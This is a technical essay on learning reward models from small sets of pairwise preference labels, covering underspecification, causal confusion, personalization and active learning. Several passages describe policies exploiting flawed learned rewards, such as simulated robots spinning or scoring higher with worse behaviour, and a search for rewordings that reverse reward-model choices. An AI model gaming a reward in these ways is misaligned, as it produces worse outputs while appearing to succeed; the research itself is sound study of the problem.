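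Wrong labels make elimination slower still. If one label in four is wrong, even accuracy, the feature the labels are meant to track, will match only about 15 labels out of 20, so a developer can't reject a feature for missing five. About 21 of the 1,000 unrelated features will match at least 15 by chance. At this error rate, it takes about 40 labels to reduce the expected number of unrelated features that still fit to one, compared with 10 if every label is right.

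One in four is a pessimistic error rate for a careful editor. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, deliberately mislabeling a quarter of their training data because human annotators typically agree on only 60–75% of comparisons. But the rate at which annotators disagree exaggerates how often each one is wrong. Two people who share a standard and independently mislabel 15% of pairs will agree only about 75% of the time.

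Finally, counting features one by one ignores combinations. If a scoring layer the size of Xu and colleagues', with a free weight on each of its 4,096 inputs, were fitted from scratch to 12 comparisons, there would be at least 4,084 independent ways to change the weights without changing any of the 12 score gaps. Unless the pairs were unusually repetitive, some set of weights would fit even 12 labels chosen by flipping a coin. In practice, which of the possible weights training selects depends in large part on what the underlying language model learned before it was trained on any labels.

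### What no number of comparisons can settle

A separating pair can resolve the confusion between accuracy and length, but other questions would stay open even if the editor labeled pairs forever. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out these questions for several kinds of data by grouping together all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data. More data of that kind can identify the right group but can't distinguish between its members.

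With comparisons of chatbot answers, one such group contains reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, since the formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. This makes scores from different models easier to compare, but it is only a convention. It can't show whether the editor thought the refund answers were better overall than the password answers, because she never compared the two.

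Skalse and colleagues study sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements, where a labeler can make more varied comparisons. Suppose she compares every possible stretch of behavior with every other, including a single step with no step at all, and her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlimited data would then determine the reward for every step that can occur. If she compares only complete episodes, reward can still be shifted between earlier and later steps without affecting her choices, as long as the total for every episode changes by the same amount.

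A labeler who never makes mistakes reveals less about the size of the gap between two answers than one who sometimes does. If the editor picks A over B in 82% of many repeated choices, the formula implies a gap of 1.5. If she picks A every time, the gap could be any positive number, and her picks show only the order of the answers. Skalse and colleagues stress that learning the gap from a labeler's mistakes requires knowing the exact form of the noise and having unlimited data. Ten different pairs, each labeled once, provide almost none of this information.

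A ranking is enough for choosing between two finished answers, but it may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a standard reply scores 2, while a custom reply is equally likely to score 3 or 0. The standard reply has the higher average, 2 compared with 1.5. Squaring the scores keeps 0, 2 and 3 in the same order, so a labeler who never errs would make the same picks. But the custom reply now has the higher average, 4.5 compared with 4.

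Ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same decision. For example, the unknown constants matter only when someone compares scores across prompts.

The line between the two kinds of ambiguity also depends on which answers are available. If the chatbot never writes a short accurate answer, no number of comparisons between its answers will separate accuracy from length. This ambiguity is the kind that can be resolved in principle, but the editor can't resolve it with the pairs she is given.

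As long as the chatbot keeps writing the same kinds of answers, the confusion does little harm, because the longer answer really is the more accurate one. The trouble starts when someone uses the scores to change what the chatbot writes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the learned reward as a mixture of two parts:

r = α × q + (1 - α) × s

Here q is how acceptable an output really is, s is a feature the preference data happened to reward, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The editor's model after eight comparisons corresponds to an α of ½, with accuracy as q and length as s. If training makes it easy to add length without adding accuracy, the chatbot can score higher with worse answers. The paper includes a simple case in which training on such a reward lowers the share of acceptable outputs, even though the reward predicted people's preferences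 well before training.

### High test scores and bad behavior

Researchers call it causal confusion when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause of the labels. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives an example from a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In training the coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Direction plays the same role here as length does in the editor's first eight pairs.

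*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in learning from comparisons. The researchers used simulated robots and took the labels from a known reward function, so the labels in their main experiments were consistent and correct. They trained small neural networks on the comparisons, then trained a robot to maximize the learned reward. The table shows how often the learned reward ranked new pairs correctly and how often the robot succeeded at its task.

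| Task | 780 comparisons: test accuracy | 780 comparisons: robot succeeds | 52,326 comparisons: test accuracy | 52,326 comparisons: robot succeeds | Robot trained on the true reward succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 93.9% | 4.0% | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 89.1% | 5.7% | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 86.9% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

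In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the robot's poor behavior a higher score than the behavior of a robot trained on the true reward, so the problem was not just that the robots had failed to find good behavior.

In the feeding task, nearly all the example movements brought the spoon toward the mouth from the front. The learned reward kept rising in that direction, so it was highest when the spoon was behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movement was slightly associated with high reward in the examples, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

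High test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs and had the same accidental correlations. The editor would have the same difficulty if she set aside two of her eight pairs as a test. The more accurate answer is also longer in those two, so a model that rewards only length would get both right.

Tien and colleagues also tried removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints. This greatly improved the reaching task but not the feeding task, where the confusion involved a relevant input. When they added realistic labeling mistakes, the robots behaved much worse even though test accuracy stayed high. In one set of these experiments, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. In some cases, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behavior than one with 98.5%.

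More data helped in a simpler task, which rewarded a simulated animal mostly for running forward. The learned reward was wrong with 780 comparisons but roughly right with 7,140. The scratching task, however, stayed unsolved even with the largest data set, error-free labels and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly recorded whether a scratch had happened. The failure may therefore have been due less to what the comparisons left undecided than to what the network could compute from its inputs.

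Even the smallest of these sets has more comparisons than a small label set, but the 780 comparisons were all the possible pairs among only 40 movements. A labeler who never errs is in effect ranking those movements, and a ranking of 40 items contains no more information than about 160 yes-or-no answers. This makes the result more relevant to an editor with a few hundred labels, although robot movements have little in common with paragraphs about refunds.

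### Models that agree on familiar answers and split on new ones

If the labels fit more than one concept, two training runs may produce reward models that learn different ones. Researchers have tested this mostly with tens of thousands of comparisons. Their results show that underspecification persists at that scale, but they don't measure how much ten comparisons leave undecided.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, again with different seeds. One task, scoring an assistant's replies, used about 22,000 comparisons. On new pairs like those in training, the 25 medium-sized models averaged 68.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

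The models differed much more when they were used to select the best of several answers. Given 16 assistant replies or 16 summaries of a Reddit post, two models built on different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time. Models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's top answer clearly lower than that model did. This gap remained with larger models.

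Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because several of the 16 answers may be nearly equal in quality, and two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time. The models may also have disagreed on familiar pairs despite their similar accuracy, since two models that are each right 69% of the time can be wrong about different pairs. More tellingly, as Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to produce summaries that one reward model scored highly, the 25 models ranked its new summaries less and less alike.

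Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. On four standard test sets, the ten scores for a single response typically had a variance of about 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied substantially from model to model. The models therefore differed by more than a constant added to all of each model's scores, which would change neither the gap nor any ranking.

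The ten models were less independent than this suggests. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete model, then attached nine more scoring layers to it, froze everything underneath and trained only the scoring layers. Disagreement among the ten layers is notable because they all receive the same internal numbers, so it must come from the layers themselves. However, this training lasted only half a pass through the data, so some of the disagreement may be left over from the layers' random starting weights. Variation in the gap also doesn't show how often the models ranked different options first, since they could all score the same option higher and differ only in the size of the gap.

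Training a group of models on the same labels is a limited test of whether those labels settled the concept, because the models can agree even when the labels left something open. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement. In the example with eight pairs, regularized training sets both weights to 0.98 on every run. Ten models trained that way would agree perfectly, and all ten would give the same score to a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. Eisenstein and colleagues saw something similar in practice, where all the models in a group made some of the same mistakes.

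A reward model's choice between two answers can also change when the answers are reworded. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports tests of four finished models in which researchers reworded both answers in a pair while trying to preserve their meaning. They located the words that most affected the scores, had GPT-4o rewrite those passages, and repeated this until the model changed its choice, up to 15 times. On a set of conversations about harmful topics, this reversed between 31% and 53% of the originally correct choices. Adding a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one reversed between 27% and 76%. The researchers attribute the reversals to features that predict the labels in training but change easily with the wording.

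The procedure searched for words that would change a choice, so these rates show that such rewordings exist but not how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect. Some rewordings may also have changed something a person would care about. In one example, a gentle remark about drinking became "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to," which a reader might reasonably like less. An answer that ends with a warning that it may be harmful is also arguably worse.

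None of the tests involved a small label set, but a model trained on one would have little protection against this kind of instability. The editor's ten pairs probably don't include two answers that say the same thing in different words. Even if they did, she would have to pick one answer, and the model would learn to reward the wording she happened to choose.

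## How reward models that learn from few examples fill the gaps

A huge number of scoring rules fit the editor's ten picks, but a finished reward model gives each new answer one score. The picks alone don't determine that score, so it also depends on the model's prior, which is anything that favors some rules over others before the model sees a label. Most of the prior comes from pretraining, when the underlying language model learns from text, and the rest comes from the method a developer uses to turn labels into scores. Some of these methods reduce the effect of chance patterns in the picks, while others multiply it.

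### A scoring layer on frozen features

One common method, which Xu and colleagues use, trains a small scoring layer on a frozen language model's features, the numbers it uses to represent each answer. If the layer is a weighted sum with the same L2 regularization as in the earlier example, the best weights have a simple form. Write d for the winner's features minus the loser's, and p for the probability that the fitted model gives to the editor's pick. Then

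weights = (1 - p1) × d1 + (1 - p2) × d2 + ... + (1 - p10) × d10

The model therefore scores a new answer by how much more its features resemble those of the answers she picked than those of the answers she rejected. Pretraining determines which features count as similar. If the language model represents a warm refund answer and a warm password answer in similar ways, a preference for warmth in one will carry over to the other. If the two answers in each of her ten pairs match along some direction in feature space, the model gives that direction no weight.

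The formula does not remove coincidences in the sample, so any feature that the labeler's preferred responses happened to share goes into the weights along with what she wanted.

Tao and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,000 comparisons as the scoring layer over a model's frozen features. They had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers, then scored the choices with a separate reward model trained on much more data. The small network's choices averaged 1.43 on conversations and 0.78 on Reddit summaries, compared with 1.49 and 0.69 for a fully fine-tuned model. So the frozen features contained most of what fine-tuning could extract from 1,000 labels. But the separate model represents a general standard, so the test doesn't measure how well either method would learn one editor's taste.

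### Examples in the judge's prompt

A developer can also skip training and paste the labeled pairs into a judge model's prompt. This often doesn't help on general tests. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three judges five labeled pairs each. Average accuracy across four benchmarks fell from 81.8% to 79.3% for the smallest judge and from 86.3% to 85.2% for the strongest. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, eight examples raised one model's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.6% and lowered another's from 57.9% to 50.7%.

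These judges may not have been using the labels to infer what the user prefers. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied small reward models that read a user's past comparisons in the prompt. They swapped the labels on those comparisons, so that every preferred answer became a rejected one. The swapped labels describe a user with the opposite taste, so most predictions should have reversed, but 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

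The models did use the examples, since including them raised accuracy on the training pairs from 48% to 97% on one data set. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on other clues in the history, such as which questions the user had asked. If a judge treated the editor's examples this way, the topics of her ten pairs could influence its scores more than her picks did. Larger models may do better, but the result suggests that a judge may not follow a preference even when the prompt contains it.

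Their remedy changes a small part of the model for each user. Each comparison adds an adjustment that raises the score of answers like the winner and lowers the score of answers like the loser. Reversing a label reverses its adjustment, and since the adjustments are summed, their order shouldn't matter if the model processes each pair separately. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. However, it would also learn a chance pattern in the sampled examples more closely than a judge whose decisions barely depend on the labels.

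### Steering with an average example

*Activation Reward Models* describes a way to use examples without keeping them in the prompt. The researchers run each labeled example through a language model and record the output of its attention heads, the components that carry information between words. They average these outputs over the examples and search for the heads whose averages are most useful. To score a new answer, they insert the averages at those heads and read off the probability of "Yes".

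A dozen examples give this method most of its gain in accuracy. Without steering, the same model's "Yes" probabilities picked the better answer 50.1% of the time on a general benchmark, no better than chance. Steering with 12 examples raised this to 76.1%, and using 130 raised it only slightly further, to 77.2%. The model could already pick the better answer 72.0% of the time when asked to choose directly, so the first dozen examples seem to have mostly brought out knowledge it already had.

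Averaging reduces the influence of incidental details that appear in only a few examples. If one winner out of twelve mentions a date, that detail contributes only a twelfth of the average. But if all twelve winners are long, the average will reflect length, and adding more long winners won't change that.

The researchers also tested whether examples could correct a known bias toward longer answers. They built pairs of answers and padded the wrong one to make it longer. Without examples, one model preferred the correct answer only 1.4% of the time. After steering with 80 such pairs, it preferred the correct answer 78.4% of the time.

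This shows that a few dozen targeted labels can overcome a strong bias, but not what the model learned instead. The wrong answer was the padded one in the test pairs too, so a model that had learned to prefer short answers would also have done well. A fair test would include some pairs in which the longer answer was correct.

### Making more data from the same labels

Other methods expand a small label set before training. The main method Tao and colleagues propose generates new features instead of new text. A small network compresses each answer's features to a short list of numbers (16 in practice), adds random noise, and expands the result into the features of a synthetic answer. The method then pairs synthetic preferred and rejected answers to make new comparisons.

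With eight times the original data, the average score of the chosen answers rose from 1.43 to 2.20 on conversations and from 0.78 to 1.48 on summaries. Expanding a set of 100 labels fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. These gains were much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Tao and colleagues prove that a synthetic pair has nearly the same gap in quality as the original pair if the noise is small and the network reconstructs features accurately. A synthetic pair this close to the original would also tend to preserve accidental differences. If the winner was longer, most of its synthetic copies will probably look longer too. Compression could remove some accidental details, but only those not captured in the 16 numbers.

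Duplicating labels can make a reward model rely more on an accidental correlation. Suppose a developer replaced each of the editor's eight picks in which accuracy and length went together with eight exact copies. The regularized model's weight on length would rise from 0.98 to 1.78. The copies would add no evidence that the editor likes length, but regularization would have less effect because the model would be fitted to 64 labels instead of eight.

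The published formula also allows comparisons between the preferred answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another. The editor's preferred refund answer would then count as better than her rejected password answer. She never compared the two, so the formula fills this gap with an assumption.

*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) uses written reasoning to get more training data from the labels. The method is meant for small data sets, though the main experiments used 3,000 comparisons. For each comparison, a language model writes several judgments without being shown which answer the labeler preferred. The method then uses the label to sort the judgments into correct and incorrect, and pairs every correct one with every incorrect one for further training.

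If k of n judgments match the label, the number of training pairs is

k × (n - k)

With five judgments, a label produces six pairs when two or three of them match it, and four when one or four do. It produces no pairs when all five match or all five fail to match. The method therefore produces the most pairs from labels on which the model is undecided. It drops labels that the model would always predict, which is reasonable because the model has little to learn from them. But it also drops labels that the model would never predict, and those may be the editor's most unusual preferences.

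It also gives more weight to pairs of judgments the model wrote with confidence. This can speed up learning from a correct label, but if the editor clicked the wrong answer, the model's confident and correct judgment becomes an example of what to avoid.

Trained this way, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% on a general benchmark. A conventional reward model trained on the same 3,000 comparisons scored 61.2%, below the 65.0% that the original language model scored when acting as a judge. On a medical data set, the new method scored 83% and the conventional model 68%. Zhao and colleagues give one result per setting, so it is hard to tell how much these scores depend on the particular 3,000 comparisons.

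### Turning picks into written criteria

A system can store what it learned from the editor's picks as a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, instead of as numerical weights. It then gives the rubric to a judge. Xie and colleagues did this with 70 comparisons. For each one, a language model proposed criteria that would explain the pick, and a judge applied them to the same pair. If the judge chose the wrong answer, the language model revised the criteria, up to ten times. The system then selected a varied set of about 60 criteria and organized them under five headings.

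On one benchmark, the rubric raised a small judge's accuracy from 74.4% to 80.9% with about 70 labels. A specialized reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%.

The checking step helps when the labels are correct. In another test, criteria that passed it led to 82.3% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for criteria written in one attempt. But a language model can find a reason for almost any choice, so if the editor clicked on the wrong answer, the system would keep revising until it had a criterion that justified the mistake.

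The selection step might then keep that criterion. It represents each criterion as a vector and looks for a set with a high coding rate, a measure of how varied the set is. For vectors of length 1, at the paper's setting, one criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. Twenty picks that all support accuracy may therefore contribute little more than one, and a strange criterion from a single misclick could be kept because nothing else resembles it. In a scoring layer, by contrast, twenty picks for accuracy would shift the weights much further than one misclick.

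Written criteria may still be better overall, because the editor can read "prefer the more detailed answer" and delete it, which she can't do with 4,096 weights.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) writes five candidate rubrics for each labeled pair and revises any that fail to support the label. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) keeps adding criteria while a language model is training, because a rubric written at the start can miss problems that appear later. Adding criteria this way improved results by up to eight percentage points over rubrics people wrote in advance. *C2* (2026), however, reports that rubrics a reward model wrote for itself made its judgments worse, and trains the model on both helpful and misleading rubrics to correct this.

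### When the learner's own order matters

The order of the examples makes no difference to a regularized weighted sum if training runs to the end, but it can matter if training stops after one pass. Suppose the weights start at zero and each pair changes them by (1 - p) × d, where p is the probability the model gives the winner and d is the winner's feature scores minus the loser's. In one pair the winner is both clearer and friendlier by one unit, and in the other it is only clearer. Friendliness ends up with more weight if the pair that differs in both comes first, because p is lower at that point and the update is larger.

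| Order of pairs | Final weight on clarity | Final weight on friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer and friendlier first | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Only clearer first | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The model always gives each answer in the first pair a 0.50 probability of winning, so that pair produces a large change. By the second pair, the model already predicts that the clearer answer will win, so the change is smaller. The model gives friendliness more weight if it appears early, which is a primacy effect in the learner.

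Contradictory picks have the opposite effect. If the friendlier answer wins the first pair and loses the second, the weight on friendliness rises to 0.50 and then falls to -0.12. The second change is larger because the model had predicted that the friendlier answer would win again, so the last pick determines which answer the model prefers. Training with more passes and smaller steps would reduce both effects. In a large network, the random seed can also affect the result, as it did for the 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained.

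Order effects have been known for longer in judges that read examples in a prompt. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 report that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. When Li's group tested newer models, reordering produced a standard deviation of about two points on average. Larger models were generally steadier, though not in every case. Reordering the examples mattered less than replacing them for Gemma-3 27B (1.6 points against 2.6), but slightly more for GPT-5 nano (2.3 against 2.0).

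More recent papers still report order effects. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026) describes them as widespread in models that handle text and images. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that adding examples to the prompt made order matter less in tasks that don't require reasoning, but more when the examples included worked reasoning. A judge that reads the editor's written reasons might be closer to the second case, but these studies didn't test that.

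Some of the changes attributed to order may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models, allows for this by subtracting the rate at which answers change when the order stays the same.

One remedy is to try many orders of the examples and keep the best. Li and colleagues found that testing up to 128 orders recovered nearly all of the possible gain. But they needed about 250 more labeled examples to identify a good order, and the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set. Someone with only ten labels can't do this, but they could average the judge's scores over several orders, which requires no new labels.

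### Has anyone tried a different small set?

Researchers would have to repeat the whole procedure with different label sets of the same size to find out how much a result depends on which examples happened to be labeled. The main results of these studies rarely include that test.

| Study | Labels | What the main results vary |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 1,000, and as few as 100 | Three runs, without stating whether the labels changed |
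| *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* | 12 to 130 per category | The number of examples |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3,000 | The language model and the test |
| Xie and colleagues | 70 | The judge and the source of the labels |

The choice of examples may have affected the steering results. Accuracy on difficult chat questions was 58.6% with 12 examples, 56.4% with 20, 60.4% with 40, and 57.1% with 80 and again with 130. More examples should not make a method worse, so part of this variation probably comes from which examples the researchers used, or from noise in the test.

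The Reddit data used in *One Adapts to Any* would allow a better test. In that data, 40 people each labeled about 3,750 pairs, so researchers could draw dozens of separate sets of 50 pairs from the same person and compare the reward models learned from each set.

### The case for very few labels

There is a good argument that this caution is excessive. A modern language model already has some representation of accuracy, politeness, brevity and thousands of other concepts, so a labeler who wants politeness only needs to indicate that concept, not teach it. Ten accurate picks are enough to rule out nearly all of 1,000 unrelated alternatives.

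Several results support this. Steering with 12 examples worked almost as well as steering with 130, and a rubric from 70 comparisons beat a reward model trained on millions. The prior also helps protect against sampling accidents. If the preferred answers happen to mention a date, a model that assigns a very low probability to anyone wanting this can dismiss the coincidence, while a learner without a prior would treat it as evidence of a preference.

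The difficulty is that a prior protects against unusual preferences in the same way. Suppose the model gives a probability of 90% to the usual idea of a good answer and 1% to the editor's own idea, and the two disagree on one pair in five. Suppose also that her picks follow her own idea 82% of the time. Ten pairs will include about two that separate the ideas. If she picks according to her own idea both times, the odds move in its favor by

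(0.82/0.18)^2 ≈ 21

The usual idea began 90 times as probable as hers, so it is still about four times as probable. Because some of her picks will favor the usual idea, it takes about 23 comparisons on average for the two to become equally probable. If the ideas disagree on only one pair in fifty, it takes about 230. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few labels can be enough to learn ordinary taste and far too few to learn unusual taste.

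General benchmarks can't distinguish these two situations, because they mostly reward widely shared standards. The rubric experiment contains two signs that much of the gain came from the model's usual standard. A human-written prompt that used no labels raised the small judge from 74.4% to 78.9% on the same benchmark, more than two thirds of the gain from the learned rubric. Over all four benchmarks, the learned rubric had a larger advantage. Rubrics from human labels also did about as well as rubrics from GPT-4 labels, with averages of 84.6% and 84.4%.

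### Whose concept does the model select?

The usual idea of a good answer also varies between language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The models scored one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models tended to favor words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom".

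The difference was already present in the language models before they became reward models. To see whether labels could remove it, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both language models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Larger data sets made it smaller, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen.

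The editor may need fewer than 100,000 labels. Few of those comparisons can have concerned love or freedom, whereas hers would concern the answers she cares about. Eighty examples overturned one model's preference for length, which suggests that direct evidence can change a prior quickly. The danger is in the many questions that her ten pairs don't cover. On those, her reward model will follow its base model, so she would get different judgments if the developer had started from a different base model.

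Personal reward models provide a more direct test, because the right answer is what one person prefers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) studied users who had typically labeled 5 to 15 pairs. Its method has a language model guess why the user made each choice and keeps the explanations that lead to correct predictions. It then writes a short description of the user, called a persona, and selects some of the user's comparisons to show with it.

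With a large judge, this raised accuracy on real users' choices from 56.7% to 62.0%. Five comparisons were enough to make the judge more accurate than it was without personal information, and each additional one added about 0.8 percentage points. The gain seems to come from the selected comparisons, since the judge reached 62.0% without the persona and only 53.7% with the persona alone.

An ordinary reward model, trained on about 23,000 comparisons mostly from other people, did much better, at 71.5%. Adding the personal information raised this to 72.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Knowing what people in general prefer helped far more than knowing a few of one user's choices. Xu and colleagues' method, with 12 labels per user, was likewise only about three points better than a shared model.

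Most of a typical persona would have suited a random user about as well as the user it was written for. Some users had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues had a language model check whether each persona matched its user's statement. The best personas matched 56% of the time, compared with 46–47% when they were paired with random users.

Part of the explanation may be that people really do want similar things. But a model that relies on what most people want will fail where people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model averages their choices and gives both answers nearly the same score, which suits neither user.

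A developer can instead build the prior from individual people. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* starts with a collection of earlier users' choices between pairs of screen designs. Each answer from a new user raises the weight of earlier users who would probably have agreed with it and lowers the weight of the rest. To predict the new user's next choice, the system finds similar pairs in the collection and takes a weighted vote of the earlier users' choices.

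This approach needs few answers because the new user only has to show which earlier users she resembles. It can also resist a sampling accident, since one odd pick won't create a taste that nobody in the collection has. For the same reason, it can't learn a taste that is new to the collection. If every earlier user liked crowded screens and she prefers empty ones, her answers can only shift weight among people who disagree with her.

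## How the first labels influence what is labeled next

When the screen-design system learned a new user's taste, each of her answers also determined her next question. Many methods choose questions this way to reduce the number of labels they need, which researchers call active learning. A model trains on the first labeled examples, called the seed set. Software uses that model to choose new pairs, the labeler compares them, and the model trains again on the larger set. Some systems also use the reward model to train the chatbot, which then writes the answers for later pairs. Either way, the editor sees only the answers this process produces, so if her first labels left something out, she may never see a pair that would reveal it.

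### A kind of answer that never comes up

In the editor's first eight comparisons, the more accurate answer was also longer, and the regularized model gave accuracy and length a weight of 0.98 each. Suppose she also prefers a one-line answer that links to the right help page over a full written answer. None of the eight pairs included such a one-line answer. A link states few facts itself, so suppose it scores one unit lower than the full answer on the model's measure of accuracy and two units lower on length. The full answer's total score is then 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 higher, and the model gives it a 95% chance of winning.

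The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs with predicted probabilities closest to 50%. It handles the confusion between accuracy and length well because the model gives a short accurate answer exactly a 50% chance of being preferred to a long inaccurate one. The software would therefore select that pair for labeling next.

The same rule works badly for links, because the model is confident and wrong about them. The software won't show the editor a link beside a full answer as long as it has other pairs with closer scores. It might show her two links, since the model scores them about equally, but her choice would reveal only which link was better.

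Training the chatbot on these scores makes the gap harder to fill. In a common idealization, training multiplies each answer's frequency by exp(score), then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. If links started at 5% of answers and full answers made up the rest, links would fall to about 0.3%. Even randomly chosen pairs would then rarely include a link.

### Rules for choosing the next pair

Other selection rules look for different things:

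- Ensemble disagreement trains several models on the labels and asks about the pairs on which their predictions differ most.
- Expected information gain picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the model's weights. It needs a model that keeps track of many possible weights and their probabilities.
- Diversity rules spread the questions out, so that every unlabeled answer resembles some labeled one. They can ignore the model's predictions entirely.

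One rule for choosing the next pairs to label can miss a confusion that another would reveal. Uncertainty sampling would select pairs that test whether the model has confused accuracy with length, but ensemble disagreement would not, because regularized models trained on the eight pairs all agree.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combine uncertainty with diversity. They argue that a useful comparison has an outcome that is hard to predict and two answers that differ a lot. A chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either of them is. For a single pair, ignoring earlier labels, the idea reduces to

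information = p × (1 - p) × (squared difference between the two answers' features)

The table applies this to the editor's model.

| Pair | Probability of the model's favorite | p × (1 - p) | Squared difference | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short accurate answer, long inaccurate answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Long accurate answer, short inaccurate answer | 0.88 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Full answer, link | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.24 |
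| Two nearly identical links | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

Ranking pairs by uncertainty alone ties the pair of nearly identical links with the best pair and puts the pair with a full answer and a link last. If the ranking also counts how much the two answers differ, the nearly identical links fall to last place, and the pair with a full answer and a link moves slightly ahead of an ordinary pair.

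Shen and colleagues tested eight rules with three language models. The two that extend this formula to whole batches of pairs gave the best and most stable results, while the others varied much more between runs. Smaller batches also helped, probably because the model could update more often. But the smallest batch had 125 comparisons, and another reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show what happens when one person labels ten comparisons.

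Researchers still disagree about which pairs to ask labelers to compare. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favors pairs with nearly equal scores, because they are the most ambiguous. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two rules that favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The editor would get nearly opposite questions from the two approaches, though their goals differ somewhat, since a large gap may be more useful for training a chatbot than for measuring a labeler's exact standard.

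Most of these rules depend on the current model, which is at its worst when it has trained only on the seed set. Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, note that a model's confidence is unreliable when it has few labels. They chose the first examples by how poorly a pretrained language model predicted the text, which requires no labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that many rules for choosing comparisons rely on approximations around the current reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good those approximations are.

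### Clusters that stay missing

The editor's links are what researchers call a missed cluster, a group of similar items that active learning passes over. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, show that more labels may never fix the problem. In their example, the items lie along a line in four groups, and the learner must choose one cut-off and mark everything to its right as positive.

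| Group, from left to right | Share of items | True label |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | negative |
| Second | 5% | positive |
| Third | 5% | left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | positive |

Five randomly chosen starting items have a 59% chance of all coming from the two large groups. The first cut-off then falls in the third group, between the two large ones. Every later question is also about an item in the third group, because the learner asks about the items it is least certain of, which are those nearest the cut-off. It finds the exact boundary within the third group but gets the whole second group wrong, for an error of 5%. A cut-off to the left of the second group would have an error of only 2.5%, but the learner won't find it even with unlimited labels.

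The effect also appears in real text. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, report that after 100 rounds of active learning on Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters. In one category, a classifier that started from ten labeled documents and chose 200 more found 54% of the relevant stories, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on all the labels. Of the stories the first classifier marked as relevant, 83% were relevant, so someone who checked only those would have noticed little wrong.

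Such failures may be hard to detect. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006), gives evidence that no general and efficient method can remove the bias in actively chosen training data and identify which categories a classifier has learned. It also describes situations in which active learning succeeds anyway.

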